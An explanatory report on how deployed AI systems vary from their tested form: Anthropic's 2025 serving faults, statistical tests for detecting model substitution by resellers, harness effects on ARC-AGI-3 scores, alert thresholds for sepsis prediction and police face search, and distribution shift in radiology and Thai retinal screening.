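The routing fault sent ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context limit of one million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent many more short requests to these servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, so the same model was much less reliable on one service than on another during the same weeks.

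Some users were also harmed more than others, because follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, even if it was the wrong one. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

The other two faults occurred only on TPU servers in Anthropic's own service. A wrong setting there occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

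The compiler fault had a longer history. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, but Google's compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the selection. Engineers noticed the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Unrelated changes, such as switching debugging tools on or off, could make the fault appear or disappear. Anthropic replaced the routine with an exact one, which by then was only slightly slower.

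Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users, but these did not reveal the faults. One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a corrupted token need not change the final answer. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect in an average score. If it affects 0.8% of requests and makes half of those answers wrong, accuracy falls by 0.4 points, less than the random error of a test with 1,000 questions. User complaints did not point to one cause because the faults produced different symptoms at different rates on each service. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. Anthropic has since written more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

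All of this is Anthropic's own account. Customers cannot directly check the company's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

### Testing a service from outside

A customer can still test whether two services behave like the same model. Gao and colleagues collect answers to the same prompts, at the same settings, from a trusted copy of the model and from the service. They then compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

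MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2 E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where *y* and *y′* are two answers from the trusted copy to one prompt, *z* and *z′* are two answers from the service to that prompt, and E is the average over such pairs. The function *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

Suppose the trusted copy answers "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service answers "the blue car" and "a blue car". The two answers from each source match in two positions. The four mixed pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. To judge whether a value is unusually large, a tester can pool all the answers, split them at random many times and recompute the MMD for each split. If the real value exceeds 95% of the random ones, the test reports a difference.

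With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%. When it compared a model with itself, it raised a false alarm 4–7% of the time. It detected 8-bit versions of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters every time, but detected those of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B only 8% and 6% of the time, hardly more often than it raised false alarms. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) likewise found detection rates below 20% for quantized versions of smaller models. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a provider has not quantized a small model.

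In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four Llama models. They flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of the model. Eleven were flagged, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed on programming problems, so a large difference does not necessarily mean worse answers. Every service from Together AI passed. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded that company. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

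Another test needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but the tester has to run the original model and read its token probabilities. The tester typically generates 100 answers with the original and ranks the service's answer among them by how probable its tokens are under the original model (*DiFR*, 2025). If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely.

Both tests compare text, and a provider's hidden instructions change the text even when the weights are the right ones. Two newer tests look for behaviour that such instructions affect less. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record which one it chooses. They repeat this 50 times in each of 20 situations and add up the squared differences between the two services' shares:

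*T* = Σ (φᴿ − φˢ)².

Here φᴿ is the share of all the reference service's choices that fall on a given tool in a given situation, and φˢ is the same share for the suspect service. With one situation and two tools, if the reference service's shares are 60% and 40% and the suspect service's are 30% and 70%, then *T* = 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Random reshuffling again shows whether this value is unusually large.

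Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use obscure facts that a model barely knows. They keep numerical questions to which the model gives the same answer each time, even if the answer is wrong, because other models seldom repeat the same mistake. If the suspect service disagrees with the stored answers on *k* of *n* questions, the probability of at least that many disagreements by chance is

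Pr(*X* ≥ *k*), where *X* follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability *p*₀.

*p*₀ is a cautious upper estimate of how often the model's answers to the same question differ. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed from its earlier ones on 4.3% of 681 questions, which gives a *p*₀ of about 6.4%. The test then flags a service whose answers differ on more than roughly 8% of questions.

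Both teams compared their methods with older ones. The table shows how often each test wrongly reported a different model.

| Test | Same prompts and settings | Changed prompts or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison, measured by Wang and colleagues | 0 of 36 | 67% |
| Text comparison, measured by Fang and colleagues | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 |
| Rank of answers, measured by Wang and colleagues | 2 of 36 | 53% |
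| Tool choices (*AgentProv*) | 0 of 36 | 7% |
| Obscure facts (*KBF*) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 |

The new tests also detected every substitution in these comparisons, 630 with tool choices and 155 with obscure facts. But the tests' own developers reported these figures, and the comparisons are partly unfair to Gao's test, which assumes equal settings and is meant to detect changes in the distribution of answers. A customer who wants to know which model a reseller runs needs a test that is unaffected by hidden instructions and temperature, but one who wants the same answers as from the original needs a test that detects them, because a provider's settings could spoil many answers.

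Fang and colleagues also tested 28 services from six resellers and flagged seven, six of which were selling Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold. A flag means that a service's answers differ from the reference, but it doesn't identify the cause. The differences may be related to price, since among seven resellers that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, the test flagged five of the cheap versions but only one of the expensive ones. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 11 of 24 services failed an identity check. The survey also documented a reseller that substituted GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model, when customers requested GPT-5.

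Resellers can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations, a reseller had to divert at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models, before two rounds of Fang's test detected it 95% of the time. Such a test would have had little chance of detecting Anthropic's routing fault while it affected 0.8% of requests.

### One model under two test programs

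The customer's own software adds settings too, and they can matter more than the choice of provider. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. A program called a harness passes each game state to the model and manages the record of earlier moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness, used for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories (compaction).

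| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap between harnesses is 35.9 points. Even with no reasoning effort, the model did better with OpenAI's features than at maximum effort without them. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000.

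OpenAI had described a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and sells the interface it recommends, but ARC Prize's later measurements with Astra are consistent with its result.

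The Astra result shows that a score on long tasks depends on both the model and the software that manages its memory. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the other harness to see what a model can do with its maker's tools. The two runs do not separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction, and the gap between the scores could be much smaller on short tasks that need no memory of earlier steps.

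Comparing scores from the two harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

A customer's program can discard a model's reasoning in the same way with any provider. Moonshot's API now checks that each request correctly sends back the model's earlier reasoning.

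## Alert thresholds and other settings chosen at each site

Hospitals and police forces also choose settings for the devices they buy, and the most important is usually the alert threshold. The same threshold can produce a manageable number of alerts in one hospital and far too many in another, because the scores and the share of patients who are ill differ between hospitals.

### What a threshold trades

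Suppose an early-warning model scores 100 patients, of whom 10 are ill. With a threshold of 30, it raises alerts for 8 of the ill patients and 18 of the healthy ones. With a threshold of 50, it raises alerts for 5 ill patients and 4 healthy ones. The higher threshold avoids 14 false alarms but misses 3 more cases. No change of threshold can reduce both false alarms and missed cases, because raising it can only remove alerts and lowering it can only add them.

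The best setting depends on the harm each error does. Let *p* be a patient's probability of being ill, and suppose that a missed case does *M* times as much harm as a false alarm. An alert is then worthwhile if *pM* > 1 − *p*, or

*p* > 1 / (1 + *M*).

If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the alert threshold should be a predicted risk of 10%. On a ward with few nurses, a false alarm does more harm because it takes time from other patients, so the threshold should be higher.

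### Whether a score of 0.2 means a 20% risk

This rule requires scores calibrated at the site, so that about 20% of the patients who score 0.2 are ill. A model can rank patients well without meeting this condition. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for primary care that researchers also tested on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. The model's two versions had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.84, but 163 patients had sepsis, 1.4 to 1.5 times as many as predicted.

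A change in disease prevalence alone can cause such an error. Suppose a model is well calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill, so the odds of illness are 1 to 9. A score of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, which are 2.25 times higher. At a second hospital, 1% of patients are ill, but scores within the ill and healthy groups are distributed as before. A score of 0.2 still multiplies the odds by 2.25, but the starting odds are 1 to 99, so they rise to 1 to 44, a risk of 2.2%. The ranking of patients is unchanged, so the AUC stays the same and does not reveal the problem.

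A hospital can correct the scores with a formula if it knows how many of its patients are ill. Other devices do not output a probability, so their users must use local data to find out what a given score means.

### How many alerts are correct

In the retinal screening example, a smaller share of referrals was correct where the disease was rarer. The exact share, called the positive predictive value, follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of patients who are ill. Among *N* patients with prevalence π, a device with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* raises *N*π*s* correct alerts and *N*(1 − π)(1 − *c*) false ones. The share that are correct is therefore

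π*s* / [π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *c*)].

For a device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

- If 10% of patients are ill, the share is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%.
- If 1% are ill, it is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) = 8.3%.

To make half its alerts correct at the second site without losing sensitivity, the device would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that uses a patient's record to compute a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of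 Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

The hospital used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range. At this setting, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the sepsis cases) who had not received antibiotics in time. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic's documents listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

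Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. Epic said a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses, and that each health system has to set its own. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

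Epic is right that a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms. But the model would then have missed at least the same 67% of cases, and probably more. The AUC is calculated across all thresholds, so changing the threshold could not have raised it above 0.63.

A stronger defence is that Epic and the Michigan study defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap between the two AUCs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically useful. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the accuracy and warning time of another, locally trained model varied substantially with the definition.

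The number of alerts that staff can handle may also change. Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources.

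### Nine hospitals in one network

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, investigated why the Epic sepsis model did better in some hospitals than in others, using data from more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

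The prevalence formula gives a higher share of correct alerts where more patients are ill, but only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In these hospitals, the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it less well where sepsis was more common, which limits the formula's use. With only nine hospitals, it is hard to tell which patient characteristic was responsible, since these characteristics tend to occur together.

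### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals can also fine-tune it on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. For each system, they found the alert threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

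| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and threshold. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version and 95 were using the new one.

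The scores were still on different scales after fine-tuning. A score of 20 was above the 60% threshold in Michigan but well below it at the other three systems. Fine-tuning changes a model's internal numbers, so strictly speaking the four systems were running four different models.

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because a smaller share of its patients had sepsis. With Oregon's sepsis rate, the formula gives about 51% of MetroHealth's alerts as correct, instead of 20%. The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, where all the patients came from large specialist hospitals. This agrees with the results from the nine hospitals.

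The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour when no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, sensitivity falls to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. The speed of a hospital's laboratory therefore affects how many cases the device can find.

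Staff could see the alerts during this study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. However, the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, so the effect was probably small.

### Epic's suggested threshold, without local tuning

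In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems. They ran the standard version, without fine-tuning, on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals and hid the scores from staff. At a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%. Both figures are within the range of the four fine-tuned systems. Because the studies selected patients and scores differently, this does not show that fine-tuning is useless, but neither study shows how much it helps.

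Even within one health system, a single threshold had very different effects on different patients.

| Age | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 34–69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, yet a smaller share of the oldest group's alerts were correct. The model raised false alarms for nearly a third of the patients in the oldest group who didn't have sepsis. The youngest group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the model's sensitivity for that group is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

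The figures so far count each patient once, but staff may see repeated alerts about the same patient, and an alert several days before sepsis is of little use to them. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed every hour of each stay for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% of alerts were correct. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff at the four systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

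Many hospitals therefore mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this. In their simulation, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still false. In Boston, the same setting lowered the hourly AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms muted later alerts for patients who then developed sepsis. The real loss may be smaller, because the AUC does not account for the closer watch a nurse might have kept on a patient after responding to the first alert.

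### One face-search setting for British police

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs for the face of an unknown person, such as someone recorded by a security camera. The software scores each photograph's similarity to that face and can return those above a threshold as candidates for officers to check. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 such searches a month.

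The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this Cognitec software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches the database contained the right person. In 3,914 it did not, so any candidate above the threshold in those searches was a false match.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | White | Asian | Black |
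|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The ratio of almost 100 between Black and white women, which attracted press attention, is unstable because 0.1% probably represents a single search. At 0.70, the rates were 71.6% for Black women and 14.9% for white women, which is a ratio of only about five but a much larger difference in percentage points.

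At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person for 97.9% of Asian volunteers, compared with 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black volunteers. The two errors also affect different people, since a false match can turn someone in the database into a suspect, while a missed match can leave a crime unsolved.

The false-match rates would be higher in the real database, which is about 100 times larger. If every comparison had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% would rise to

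1 − (1 − 0.002)^(19,000,000/180,000) ≈ 19%.

The true increase is probably smaller, because false matches are concentrated among certain faces. Police still cannot read the error rate of their own searches from the table.

### How police chiefs chose the setting

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the decision from internal documents. Police chiefs learned of the differences between groups in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the differences but also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

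The documents do not show how many of the lost candidates were the right person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 lost only about two percentage points of correct matches and removed nearly all the false ones, which suggests that most of the lost leads were false. But the volunteers' photographs were generally good, and security cameras often produce worse images. The right person may score lower on those, so the police could lose more real matches at a strict threshold than the test indicates. Running a sample of real searches with known answers at both thresholds would help settle the question.

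The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office says the software, at its operational setting, returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false matches are large.

The Home Office relies on the officers who check every candidate, and says no decision is based on the software alone. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, complains in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only shortly before the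 results were published. The Home Office has bought replacement software that it says can run at settings without significant differences between groups.

### Local thresholds or one fixed setting

The sepsis results support adjusting thresholds locally. With Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have found fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have produced more false alarms at Emory. The breast screening service in Grampian likewise needed its own thresholds, and new ones after a software upgrade to its mammography machines.

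But a small hospital may have too few cases to set a threshold well. If it measures a sensitivity of 60% on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is about

± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*).

With Michigan's 1,345 cases, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points. With 50 cases it is 13.6 points, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis would need records of about 2,500 patients to find 50 cases, and would also have to establish which of those patients really had sepsis.

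A threshold chosen on past patients can also miss its target on new ones. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department that aimed for 80% sensitivity, with false alarms for about 7.2% of patients without sepsis. Actual sensitivity was 76%, with fewer false alarms than planned. The hospital had chosen a cautious threshold to limit false alarms, because staff had begun to ignore an earlier system that raised too many.

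Local thresholds also make results harder to compare. A maker that lets hospitals choose the threshold cannot state one sensitivity for its product, as IDx could after fixing its threshold before its trial. Sites can make their results somewhat more comparable by agreeing on a target sensitivity instead of a threshold score, as Wong and colleagues did with a target of 60%. Even then, false alarms ranged from 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth to 17% in Michigan.

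Another argument for a common threshold in police searches is that a force that chooses a low one gets more leads, while people in the database bear the risk of a false match. Hospital staff, by contrast, have a reason to limit false alarms because they have to deal with them themselves. A national threshold prevents individual forces from choosing a lower one, but the British case shows that forces can still press for a lower one together. The National Physical Laboratory also notes that different uses may need different thresholds because of image quality.

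Whoever sets the threshold needs test results for the product in use. Essex Police said it would set the threshold on its live face-recognition cameras to 0.6 or above to equalise false matches between groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, a campaign group pointed out that this figure came from a test of NEC's software, but Essex used Corsight's. Each maker's software has its own scale of scores, so a threshold of 0.6 may be stricter on one than on the other.

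## Patients, roads and working conditions unlike those in testing

Setting a device's threshold locally makes up for some differences between a test site and a new one, but not all. The patients may be older than those in the test, a road may flood, or a nurse may have to photograph eyes in poor light. Each can make a device fail for a different reason and needs a different remedy.

### Four ways in which a new place can differ

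A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use. Let *X* be the input, such as a scan, and *Y* the correct answer, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". The probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular answer is

*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*Y*|*X*) *P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*Y*) *P*(*Y*),

where *P*(*Y*|*X*) is the probability of the answer for a given input, and *P*(*X*|*Y*) is the probability of the input for a given answer.

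In covariate shift, the inputs change but their meaning does not, so *P*(*X*) differs and *P*(*Y*|*X*) stays the same. A hospital with many elderly patients sees more worn spines, but a fracture is still a fracture. A perfect model would lose nothing, whereas a real one is usually weaker on the kinds of patient it met less often in training. Suppose a fracture detector raises false alarms for 4% of younger patients without a fracture and 34% of older ones. Where one patient in ten is older, its specificity is

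0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 66% = 93%.

Where eight in ten are older, the overall figure is 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 66% = 72%. The model's performance on each age group has not changed, so testers could have predicted the fall from results reported separately for each group.

In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes, *P*(*Y*), changes, but ill patients look the same as ill patients elsewhere. The share of alerts that are correct can then fall even though sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Label shift seldom occurs alone. At the nine hospitals that ran the Epic sepsis model, the model also separated ill from healthy patients less well where sepsis was more common.

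In concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer, so *P*(*Y*|*X*) differs. A driver at a red light may turn right after stopping in most of the United States, but generally not in New York City. Similarly, in the Dutch test of IDx-DR, the right answer for a photograph depended on which grading criteria the specialists used. More photographs would not help, because somebody has to decide which criteria apply.

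A hospital can detect a change in *P*(*X*) from its images alone. Detecting a change in *P*(*Y*) requires a count of confirmed cases, and detecting a change in *P*(*Y*|*X*) requires images labelled with the correct answers, which are expensive to obtain.

The notation covers only cases in which the model receives an input and someone uses its answer. It leaves out photographs that the software rejects, uploads that fail and nurses who have no time to try again. Staff, lighting, network connections and workflow are therefore a fourth way places differ, and they can worsen results even when the model's accuracy has not changed.

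### Radiology models at other hospitals

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found six studies that had tested a diagnostic model both on data like the developers' own and on outside data. All six used CT or MRI scans. According to the review's highlights, models lost up to 24 percentage points of specificity on outside data, and sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external validations. Four of the six studies reported both sensitivity and specificity.

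| Task | Sensitivity, own data | Sensitivity, outside data | Specificity, own data | Specificity, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza, chest CT | 87.9% | 83.4% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 96% | 95% | 68% | 67% |
| Nasopharyngeal cancer, MRI | 79.5% | 74.3% | 91% | 92.8% |
| Neck fractures, CT | 85% | 86% | 94% | 70% |

Sensitivity on outside data was above 85% in only two of the four models. Specificity rose in two and fell by one point in a third, so the 24-point loss comes entirely from the neck-fracture model. The review's general claim that specificity falls most depends on that one result.

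The original study, by Harper and colleagues (2025), externally validated an algorithm that had won a 2022 competition of the Radiological Society of North America. They tested it on older trauma patients, 50 with a fracture and 50 without, according to the review. A specificity of 70% means false alarms for 15 of the 50 patients without a fracture, compared with three at the specificity measured in the competition. With so few patients, the true specificity could lie anywhere between about 57% and 83%, so specificity did fall, but the fall could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the reported size. Suleman and colleagues suggest that anatomical changes in older people or the quality of their scans may explain the fall. A different mix of ages could by itself produce a fall of this size, as in the example above.

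*SpineMAE*, a paper about a newer fracture model, lists more of Harper's results. The algorithm's AUC fell from 0.95 on the competition data to 0.85 on the outside patients. It flagged 86% of the outside patients who had a fracture but found only 58.3% of the fractured vertebrae, because detecting one vertebra is enough to count a patient as found. A doctor using it to locate injuries would therefore find it less reliable than the patient-level figure suggests. The paper also lists two evaluations of Aidoc's commercial neck-fracture product, with sensitivities of 55% and 76%. The two evaluations may have differed in both their patients and the version of the software.

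Suleman and colleagues cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter had a large drop in AUC, of 0.10 or more.

In *Deep learning to distinguish pancreatic cancer tissue from non-cancerous pancreatic tissue*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a model on CT scans from one centre in Taiwan. The model found 92.1% of tumours smaller than 2 cm in the Taiwanese tests, but only 63.1% in an American test. Finding small tumours matters most in screening because surgeons can remove more of them.

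The meta-analysis *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT* reports that the training data came from 295 people with cancer and 256 without, the two Taiwanese test sets from 328 people, and the American set from 281 people with cancer and 82 without. Only six of the 295 cancers used for training were at the earliest stage, T1. The model may therefore have learned what early tumours look like from very few examples, enough for patients scanned at the same hospital but too few for patients scanned elsewhere. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the country, hospital and patients all changed together.

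### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Thailand aims to screen 60% of its people with diabetes for retinal disease each year, but it has only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, whose answer can take ten weeks. Google offered a model that could in principle answer in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited eleven clinics over eight months to observe and interview the nurses who used the model.

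MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poorer ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. They lost time retaking or editing rejected images, some of which looked disease-free to them.

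A patient whose image failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or a day's leave. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* notes that the internet connection caused further delay, because each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload to a remote server. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours. At 90 seconds an image and one image per eye, the clinic could have uploaded images for about forty patients in that time, so something else, perhaps outages or retakes, must also have slowed the screening.

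Google first changed the screening procedure without changing the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began reviewing each rejected image alongside the patient's records, replacing the automatic referral. This spared some people an unnecessary trip but returned work to the specialists the system was supposed to relieve.

The model itself was accurate in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The retina specialists who checked the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8% and nearly the same specificity. A buyer who read only these figures would not expect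 the problems Beede and colleagues saw.

The share of ill patients a screening programme finds depends on both the device's sensitivity and the share of patients who get a result. If a device detects 91% of the ill patients it grades, but a fifth of patients get no result and never reach a specialist, the programme finds 0.91 × 0.8 = 73% of those who are ill. The loss was presumably smaller in Thailand, because patients without a result were referred, but it depended on how many of them could make the trip. A published comment, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, rates the lessons about feasibility above the accuracy figures. Google has since licensed the technology to Perceptra. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (Wang, 2025) announced about a million free screenings in Thailand over ten years.

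### The skill of the people who use the device

The benefit of a device also depends on how well its users work without it. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, reviewed trials of software that marks suspicious tissue while a doctor examines the gut with a camera. In twelve English hospitals, the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer, from 48.4% to 56.6%. In people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition with a high risk of cancer, doctors found 0.64 adenomas per examination both with and without the software. Baydili and colleagues suggest that doctors were already inspecting these patients so carefully that the software could add little.

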